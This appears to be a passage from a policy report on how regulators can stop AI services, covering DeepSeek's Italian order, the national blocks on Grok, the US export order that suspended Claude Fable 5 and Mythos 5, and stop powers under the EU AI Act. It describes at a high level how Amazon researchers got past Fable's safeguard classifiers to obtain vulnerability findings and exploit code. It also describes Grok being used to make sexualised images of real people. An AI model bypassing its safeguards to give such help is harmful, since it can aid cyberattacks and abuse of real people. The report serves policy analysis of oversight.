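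Permits for particular uses would be closer to what California did. The DMV regulated driving without a human, and when it withdrew permission for that, Cruise could still test with a human at the wheel. A permit for the retailer's refund agent might likewise cover paying refunds without staff approval. If a regulator suspended the permit, the agent could still prepare refunds, but an employee would have to approve each one. This would slow the service without ending it, and the duty to comply would fall on a retailer within the regulator's jurisdiction. But the regulator would have to assess a great many uses, and the permits would not address dangers that come from the model itself, such as helping a user make a weapon in an ordinary conversation.

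Location makes a suspension harder to enforce against an AI model than against a robotaxi. A robotaxi is in one place at a time, where police can see it and tow it, but a model can serve Californians from a server abroad. An outsider also usually cannot tell whether an employee approved a refund or an AI agent paid it alone. A law could still make an unpermitted service unlawful at once, but enforcing it would require cooperation from hosts or network companies, or chips that stop working when a licence lapses. Even Cruise's cars in Arizona and Texas stopped only because the company chose to stop them.

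The duty to report would be easier to apply to other AI systems. As a condition of its permission to carry passengers, Cruise had to send the utilities commission every report that the DMV's rules required. A permit for an AI service could require similar reports, and a regulator could suspend the permit over a false or incomplete report without first proving that the system was dangerous. But someone would still have to discover the omission. The Cruise crash had a badly injured victim, a police investigation and nine camera views, and the DMV still learned about the dragging only because another agency mentioned it. When an AI agent makes a series of bad payments, the only record may be in logs that the company holds.

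## DeepSeek in 2025 and Grok in 2026: national blocks on foreign chatbots

When a chatbot runs on servers abroad, a regulator can order the developer to stop serving local users or have access blocked within the country. In January 2025 Italy ordered the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop. A year later Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, while British and EU regulators investigated without blocking it.

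### Italy's order to DeepSeek

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek within days of its worldwide launch. According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the Italian consumer group Altroconsumo complained at the end of January 2025 that the service broke the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run the chatbot. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, why and on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China, and what they used to train the model. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's press release *IA* (2025).

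The companies behind DeepSeek replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante summarised the reply in its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), and called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in the accompanying announcement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

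The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app was missing from Apple's and Google's stores, but that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy. The site restricted new registrations, which DeepSeek blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", but anyone with an account could still log in. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante concluded that it applied. DeepSeek had just removed its app from Italian stores, which would have made it hard to argue that it had never entered the market, even if it claimed that a website open to the whole world is not aimed at Italy.

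The order imposed an immediate "definitive limitation" on processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can hardly answer users without processing what they type, so in practice this was an order to stop serving users there. The Garante issued it before finishing its investigation and did not have to show that anyone had been harmed. Its grounds included an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, storage of data in China, the lack of an EU representative, and the companies' failure to answer the regulator's main questions.

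If the companies disobeyed, they faced administrative fines and a criminal penalty. They could appeal to an Italian court within 60 days. But the Garante gave no instructions to internet providers or app stores, so closing the website to Italians was up to DeepSeek, which had just denied that the law applied to it. The Garante set no conditions for a restart and put off any further decision until the end of its investigation.

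### How a national block works, and how users get round it

A government that does not trust the developer to comply can turn to internet providers to block the chatbot. Providers can refuse to look up the site's name, so that a browser never finds the server, or they can discard traffic to the server's address. Users can get around the first method by switching to a foreign lookup service. The second is harder to avoid, but it can also block unrelated sites that share the address.

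App stores can withdraw an app in one country. This stops new downloads, but the app stays on phones that already have it, and users can often reach the service through a browser, as they could in Italy.

A government can also try to cut off a service's income. In Britain, the online safety regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers stop doing business with a service (Ofcom, 2026). This would hurt a company that sells subscriptions but would not stop a free chatbot from answering.

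A virtual private network (VPN) gets around most national blocks by sending a user's traffic through a server in another country, so the local internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. A VPN also works when the developer itself blocks users from a particular country, because the developer usually judges location by internet address.

Blocking one product also leaves other products that use the same model available. DeepSeek's model is free for anyone to use and modify, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* points out. The Garante's order binds only DeepSeek's two companies, not an Italian firm offering a copy under another name.

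Grok poses a different problem because it is also a feature of X, Musk's social network. An internet provider can block Grok's own website and app. But it sees traffic to X as a single encrypted stream, so it probably cannot block Grok there without blocking all of X.

### Grok's images and the powers to stop them

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. People used it to undress women and children in real photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas and found that over half contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those images showed people presenting as women, Computer Weekly (2026) reported. Users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is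 a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Indonesia's communications ministry could block Grok on its own authority. An initial review had found Grok lacked adequate safeguards against making pornography from photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. The ministry cut off access on 10 January under a 2020 regulation on private online services, as VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* explains.

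Before blocking Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the country's regulator, wrote to X and xAI on 3 January and again on 8 January to demand technical safeguards. X's replies focused on how users could report bad images, and the MCMC judged that they did not address risks from the tool's design, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). On 11 January the MCMC directed internet providers to block Grok on websites and mobile platforms, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). Two days later Malaysia announced legal action against both companies, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026). The Philippines also blocked Grok that month.

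Ofcom could investigate X, require changes if it found a breach, and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. It could not have X blocked without persuading a court that a block was proportionate and needed to prevent significant harm.

Ofcom's authority also did not cover much of what Grok did. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, search results and pornography. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate how images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created illegal ones. The investigation therefore did not cover a user who made such an image there and kept it private.

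The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, so the Commission could learn little about Grok from reports that were meant to warn it. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not announced an outcome by early December 2026.

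In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November under consumer protection laws. They would need a court order to force any change.

### What xAI and X changed

X's first response, in early January, was a warning from its safety account that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*).

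On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Fewer people could then misuse the tool, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit, quoted in Head Topics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

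By 15 January X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The change reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the Grok Assistant on X, and depended partly on where users were. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate such images that morning.

xAI also restricted the standalone service, which Ofcom had no power to investigate for creating such images. In October Ofcom (2026) said that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had done so after discussions with the regulator. SpaceXAI had since stopped people with UK internet addresses from using standalone Grok's image tool to view, make or share pornography. It had also stopped its "companion" chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

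These measures did not always work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

### Restarting on the company's word

Malaysia had said it would keep Grok blocked until effective safeguards were in place, especially for women and children. On 21 January its communications minister met representatives of X, who told him the safeguards now existed. The MCMC lifted the block two days later, based on the company's explanations and "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The commission promised to keep monitoring.

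Indonesia asked X for more in writing, and X sent the ministry a letter promising technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal enforcement and a procedure for handling incidents. The ministry announced on 31 January that it was conditionally restoring access to Grok, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported that officials would continuously verify these measures and could block Grok again.

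Both countries therefore restored access largely on the company's assurances and left most of the checking until afterwards, though regulators could have done more of it first. Cruise's regulators needed footage from the company's own cameras, but anyone with an account can test Grok by asking it to undress an adult volunteer in a photograph. A few hundred such requests, phrased in different ways, would have been better evidence than a letter. Testing for images of children would be harder because producing them may itself be a crime.

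### Did it help that several authorities acted?

Each authority responded to Grok under its own law and on its own timetable, and no single body directed them. The company had to deal with all of them in the same few weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | xAI and X | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia sends its first notice | | Bernama |
| 5 January | Ofcom asks X for an explanation by 9 January | | Ofcom |
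| 7 January | | X replies to Malaysia | Bernama |
| 8 January | Malaysia sends a second notice | xAI limits image tools to paying subscribers | Bernama, Reuters |
| 9 January | | X replies to Malaysia and Ofcom | Bernama, Ofcom |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | | Reuters |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | | Bernama |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X | | Ofcom |
| 13 January | Malaysia announces legal action | | LexisNexis |
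| By 15 January | | X announces limits on editing images of real people | Taylor Wessing |
| 16 January | Malaysia issues further guidance on safeguards | | The Vibes |
| 21 January | Malaysia's minister meets X | X says that safeguards are in place | The Vibes |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | | Bernama |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | | Ofcom |
| 31 January | Indonesia announces conditional access | X has made written commitments | MARKETECH APAC |
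| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation into X and xAI | | Ofcom |
| 14 October | Ofcom begins deciding whether X broke the law | SpaceXAI has added limits for UK users | Ofcom |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | | Head Topics |
| 2 December | An EU ban on "nudifier" tools takes effect | | Antena 3 |

xAI put its image tools behind a paywall before any country had blocked Grok, so the blocks cannot explain that change, unless the company saw them coming. The more useful change came within five days of the first block. But by then Ofcom had opened its investigation and Malaysia had announced legal action. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, according to TechNave's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia* (2026). Any of these could have moved the company, and so could the public outcry.

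xAI did little to clear this up. When the Associated Press asked it for comment, an automated reply came back: "Legacy Media Lies", as Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported. In November the company said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

Several authorities together plausibly got xAI to act faster than one could have. A company can tolerate losing one national market for a while, but each further block or investigation makes it harder to wait. The dates fit this explanation, but they would also fit a response to one important regulator or to bad publicity. A fair test would need a similar case in which only one authority acted. DeepSeek's case is not similar enough, because the harm was different and the company claimed to have no interest in the Italian market.

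Malaysia's experience is the best evidence that blocking achieved more than letters did. Its letters got replies about user reporting, but ten days after the block, X's representatives met the minister and said they had fixed the tool. However, X had announced its new limits by 15 January, so it may have given Malaysia only what it had already decided to do. Britain got restrictions on standalone Grok without a block, though blocks elsewhere may have helped.

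Acting separately saved time. Indonesia blocked Grok two days before Ofcom opened its investigation. If the two had needed to agree, Indonesia would have had to wait for Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear X's response. Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached the provisional decision. A mistaken block would also have affected only Indonesian users.

The disadvantage is that each country had to obtain its own remedy. SpaceXAI's later limits on pornography apply to people with UK internet addresses, so they do nothing for someone in Jakarta.

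The Grok images were also unusually easy for separate authorities to act on because users posted them publicly on X. If a chatbot helped someone build a weapon in a private conversation, regulators in several countries might all miss it.

### Censorship and overreach

Musk called the restrictions "censorship", according to the headline of a news report reposted by oliviamiwil (2026). A national block does restrict lawful speech, because it also stops people from asking Grok questions that have nothing to do with undressing anyone. In Malaysia, the minister told Parliament that the MCMC had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok. That is a small number for a nationwide block, although victims may not know that an image of them exists.

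Malaysia's MCMC called its block "preventive and proportionate" while legal proceedings continued, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Indonesia's minister described nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights, according to DW. Such deepfakes are a good reason to disable the image tool, but a weaker reason to block the whole chatbot unless the developer will not disable the tool itself. Malaysia did ask twice before it blocked Grok.

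Ofcom answered the censorship charge by saying that it does not tell platforms which posts to remove, and that British law does not require them to hide anything from people in other countries. In February it added that it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. This caution protects lawful users but gives a company that expects a long investigation less reason to act quickly.

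Vergnolle reports that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. A government can defend its companies this way whether or not the foreign regulator has a good case, and a small country may find the pressure hard to resist.

Blocking a famous chatbot may also miss most of the harm. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They argue that most of this harm is on small sites, often offshore, and they want legal duties for the app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars that serve those sites.

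Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are protecting users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. These companies can remove a banned app from their stores or search results without its developer's help.

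## The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

Indonesia and Malaysia could block a foreign chatbot only within their own borders. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The public got Fable 5, whose requests and answers were screened by smaller AI systems called classifiers. According to Perez, the classifiers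 diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

US and British government testers had spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the US government approved the release or just did not object.

Amazon researchers then found a way round the safeguards and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon took the findings to Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that he called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on Thursday 11 June, worried that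 users could "jailbreak" both models (get past their safeguards). The Irish Times dates his talks to Friday and reports that his concerns extended beyond Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials first asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and the company refused, according to a Politico story that Digital Today retold. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) explains that this was the time Anthropic had to withdraw the models before facing licensing restrictions. Some later accounts mistake it for the time Anthropic had to obey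 the Commerce Department's directive, which did not arrive until 5:21 p.m. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially maintained that there was no real issue and it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic said it never refused to resolve the problem. Both could be true if Anthropic was willing to discuss a fix but not to take the models offline while it made one. Either way, Fable stayed online until the government issued an order.

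In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Lutnick seems to have wanted that result. On a call that evening, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model could not be out at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

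### Amazon as investor, host and informant

Amazon reported the problem, the Commerce Department decided to stop Fable after an emergency meeting of senior White House officials, and Anthropic carried out the decision. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models but could not have stopped Fable alone, because Google and Microsoft also offered it through their clouds.

Amazon had also invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so a shutdown could cost it money. This makes its warning harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. But Amazon sells cloud services to governments and has reason to please them. thezvi passes on an anonymous claim that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. If that is true, the warning is weaker evidence that Amazon raised the concern on its own.

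Amazon's researchers found the flaw by prompting the model, which any skilled user could have done, so hosting the model did not obviously help them find it. Amazon's size probably mattered more afterwards, because few people who discover a jailbreak can reach the Treasury Secretary by phone.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the department. The government disclosed no specific finding when it issued the order.

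### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the need for it. It later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All the models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

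Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and chose the outside expert who saw the report, so much of this evidence comes from an interested party. But others with the report could repeat the tests.

The comparisons don't settle whether the reported technique could expose more dangerous abilities. Fable is Mythos behind a set of screens, so a way past them could give users abilities that weaker models lack, even if the first result was harmless. thezvi considers this the best argument for the order but rejects it, and proposes testing whether the technique gets Fable to exploit a vulnerability that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

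Officials could not have known that Friday how extensive the flaw was. If an attacker had used Fable to break into a power company, a later order could not have undone the damage, whereas Anthropic could restore access within a day. This is a good argument for acting fast. Even thezvi, who calls the government's case absurd, thinks the White House needs the power to demand such a takedown and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. He thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued afterwards, partly because refusing was politically reckless.

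The need for speed justifies the first few days of the suspension much better than the two weeks that followed, when both sides had time to examine Amazon's report. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". If it had been set to lapse after 72 hours unless someone confirmed it, the government would have had to say whether the evidence still supported a stop.

### Why the government used export control

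Congress had given no agency a dedicated power to order a dangerous AI model offline. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the directive, but it did not create such a power either.

Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models, but section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The order therefore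 gave Commerce no power to stop Fable and left the department's powers under export law unchanged.

Agencies had until 1 August to produce the tests and the framework, so neither was due when Fable launched. An administration official nevertheless complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order.

Export law offered a faster route. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a licence to send certain technology abroad. It normally does this by publishing a rule and inviting comments, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and privately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

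The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule let Commerce restrict access for Anthropic's foreign users and staff in the country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

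Once Commerce required a licence, the burden fell on Anthropic, as it had on Cruise. But Cruise's permit rules listed the grounds for suspension in advance, whereas Anthropic learned of the licence requirement from the letter that imposed it.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, revealing the legal provisions he cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick barred foreign nationals of every country and did not say which military-intelligence use he feared, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

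He also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four House members wrote to ask him whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process they said this section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

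It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user in Paris sends a question to an American server and gets text back, but the model's weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, but a control on them would bind only the foreign employees who handle them. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law went that far. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

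Commerce could reply that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contained the information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. But this would support a control on those answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. Commerce could also argue that access to a model slowly hands over the technology through distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

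Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the export rules exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a chatbot one. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein had written that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

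The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on whether the order was lawful. thezvi guessed that Anthropic would win such a case, but that bringing it would probably ruin any chance of a settlement. A legally weak order can still take a model offline if the developer would lose more by fighting it than by obeying.

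### Rivals left alone, allies cut off

The government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic found that that model could reproduce what Fable had done. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. That standard is coherent, but it applied equally on 9 June, when the government allowed the launch.

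Some of Anthropic's defenders suspected that a grudge motivated the order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military's use of its models, and the two were in litigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the shutdown as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", but a source familiar with the administration's thinking told the outlet that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix".

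None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite. The White House had led an effort to repair relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, and OpenAI also faced limits two weeks later. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell a security judgment from a political one. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

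The order also cut off people who had no part in the dispute. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Britain asked for an exemption and was denied, according to accounts that thezvi quotes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the *Financial Times* that allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber-defence just then.

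The Glasswing defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. Suspending only Fable would have let them keep it. Rozenshtein points out that the ban on foreign staff could also have kept some researchers from working on the repair.

Anthropic's other models kept running, so many customers could switch to them. Their contracts gave them little help. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day outage was longer than the brief ones for which providers usually pay credits, but shorter than an absence that would let a customer cancel.

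### Getting the models back

The order set no conditions for restarting the model. An official told the *Financial Times* that patching the jailbreak could be enough, while security experts warned that a fix would take weeks and that new jailbreaks might follow. The four House members asked Lutnick to tell them by 26 June what criteria he would use and who would decide.

On that day, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Fable stayed off, so the less restricted version came back first, which makes some sense because Commerce knew who would be using it.

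For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that report is accurate and CAISI meant the old safeguards too, its finding undercuts the reason for the order.

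Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. As with Cruise, the regulator wanted more than a software fix. In exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power.

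Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick defined no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by severity. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could give governments a standard for when to order a stop, which was missing in June. But some of the companies drafting it develop models it would be used to judge, so a government would need to check the scores for itself.

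### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The next day, OpenAI opened a limited preview that customers needed government clearance to join (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The company said publicly that it was acting at the government's request and did not want this to become the normal way to release a model (The National, 2026).

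CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration then lifted the limits, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that began in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these give the government access to major new models before and after release. Access for testing does not include the power to delay a launch, so OpenAI could probably have lawfully refused. But it had just seen Anthropic refuse a request and receive an order the same day. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

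Delaying a launch does less harm than suspending a running model, because no customer depends on the model yet. It also gives testers time to find faults before attackers do. But government testers had worked on Fable for weeks before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past the safeguards within days. Some faults will appear only after launch, so a government that wants to deal with them also needs a lawful way to stop a model already in use. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should provide one, with clear standards and a defined process. Two congressmen introduced a kill-switch bill in July 2026.

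## The European Union's AI Act: a chain of parties that can stop a system

The European Union already has the kind of statute Rozenshtein wants from Congress. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives duties or powers to stop a system to the employee who oversees it, the organisation that uses it, the company that built it, national regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive. However, most of the companies' duties do not apply yet.

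The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk because of the job it does, such as sorting job applicants or controlling a safety feature in a lift. A general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many jobs. Its developer has extra duties if the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole.

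The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk. A better example is an ambulance service that buys software to rank emergency calls by urgency, a use the Act lists as high-risk.

### Who can stop a high-risk system

The dispatcher who watches the software can stop it fastest. Article 14 requires the developer to let that person interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. For this software, that might mean staff rank the calls themselves. Perez points out that the requirement does not specify what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

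The ambulance service is the deployer. If it has reason to think the software may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend its own use. It must also tell the developer and the regulator without undue delay. It doesn't need the developer's agreement or proof that anyone has been hurt.

Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These measures reach every customer, but the duty depends on the developer's own view of whether the system complies. A developer that disputes the danger will probably conclude that it has nothing to correct.

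The national regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority, is the same kind of body that checks toys and machinery. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, the regulator must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act, the regulator must order the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it. The regulator sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other product law sets a shorter limit.

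If the company does not take adequate action by then, the regulator must itself restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. But the 15 days start only with the order, and the Act sets no time limit for the evaluation that comes before the order.

The regulator can also bypass the developer. Article 79 applies to "operators", which include deployers under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The regulator could therefore order every ambulance service in the country to stop using the software. This would work less well against a consumer chatbot, because people who use AI privately do not count as deployers.

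Regulators can also bypass the developer under the Market Surveillance Regulation, which the European Union (2024) applies to a wide range of products. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, a regulator can require the removal of online content about the product. If the company refuses, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app. This power suits an online shop selling dangerous toys, but it is unclear how well it would work against software that customers reach through a direct data connection. Some regulators may also need a court's approval, because the regulation lets each country decide whether its regulator can act alone.

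### A refusal in 2028

Suppose the developer first sells its call-ranking software in January 2028, after the duties for high-risk systems take effect, and then refuses to stop it. The events below are invented, but the intervals after 6 March follow the legal limits.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | A dispatcher sees the software rank stroke calls as minor and stops it. The ambulance service suspends use and informs the developer and the regulator. | Articles 14 and 26(5) |
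| 8 February | The developer replies that its software complies and keeps serving other ambulance services. | Article 20 |
| 6 March | The regulator finds a breach and gives the developer ten working days to respond. | Article 79(2); Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 18 |
| 21 March | The regulator orders the developer to fix, withdraw or recall the software within 15 working days. | Article 79(2) |
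| 11 April | The deadline passes and the developer has done nothing. | Article 79(2) |
| 12 April | The regulator bans further sales, recalls the software and notifies the Commission and the other member states. | Article 79(5) |
| 12 July | Nobody has objected, so the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. | Article 79(8) and (9) |

The other ambulance services could have kept using the software for about nine weeks after the dispatcher's warning. That figure includes a guess of four weeks for the evaluation, and a real evaluation could easily take longer.

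The regulator could have moved much faster after 6 March. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterwards, and it could have set a one-day deadline. The recall would then have come on 8 March.

### From one country to the whole EU

A regulator's recall first applies only in its own country. The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, regulators elsewhere must also restrict the system. Under the 72-hour design described earlier, by contrast, the stop would end if nobody responded.

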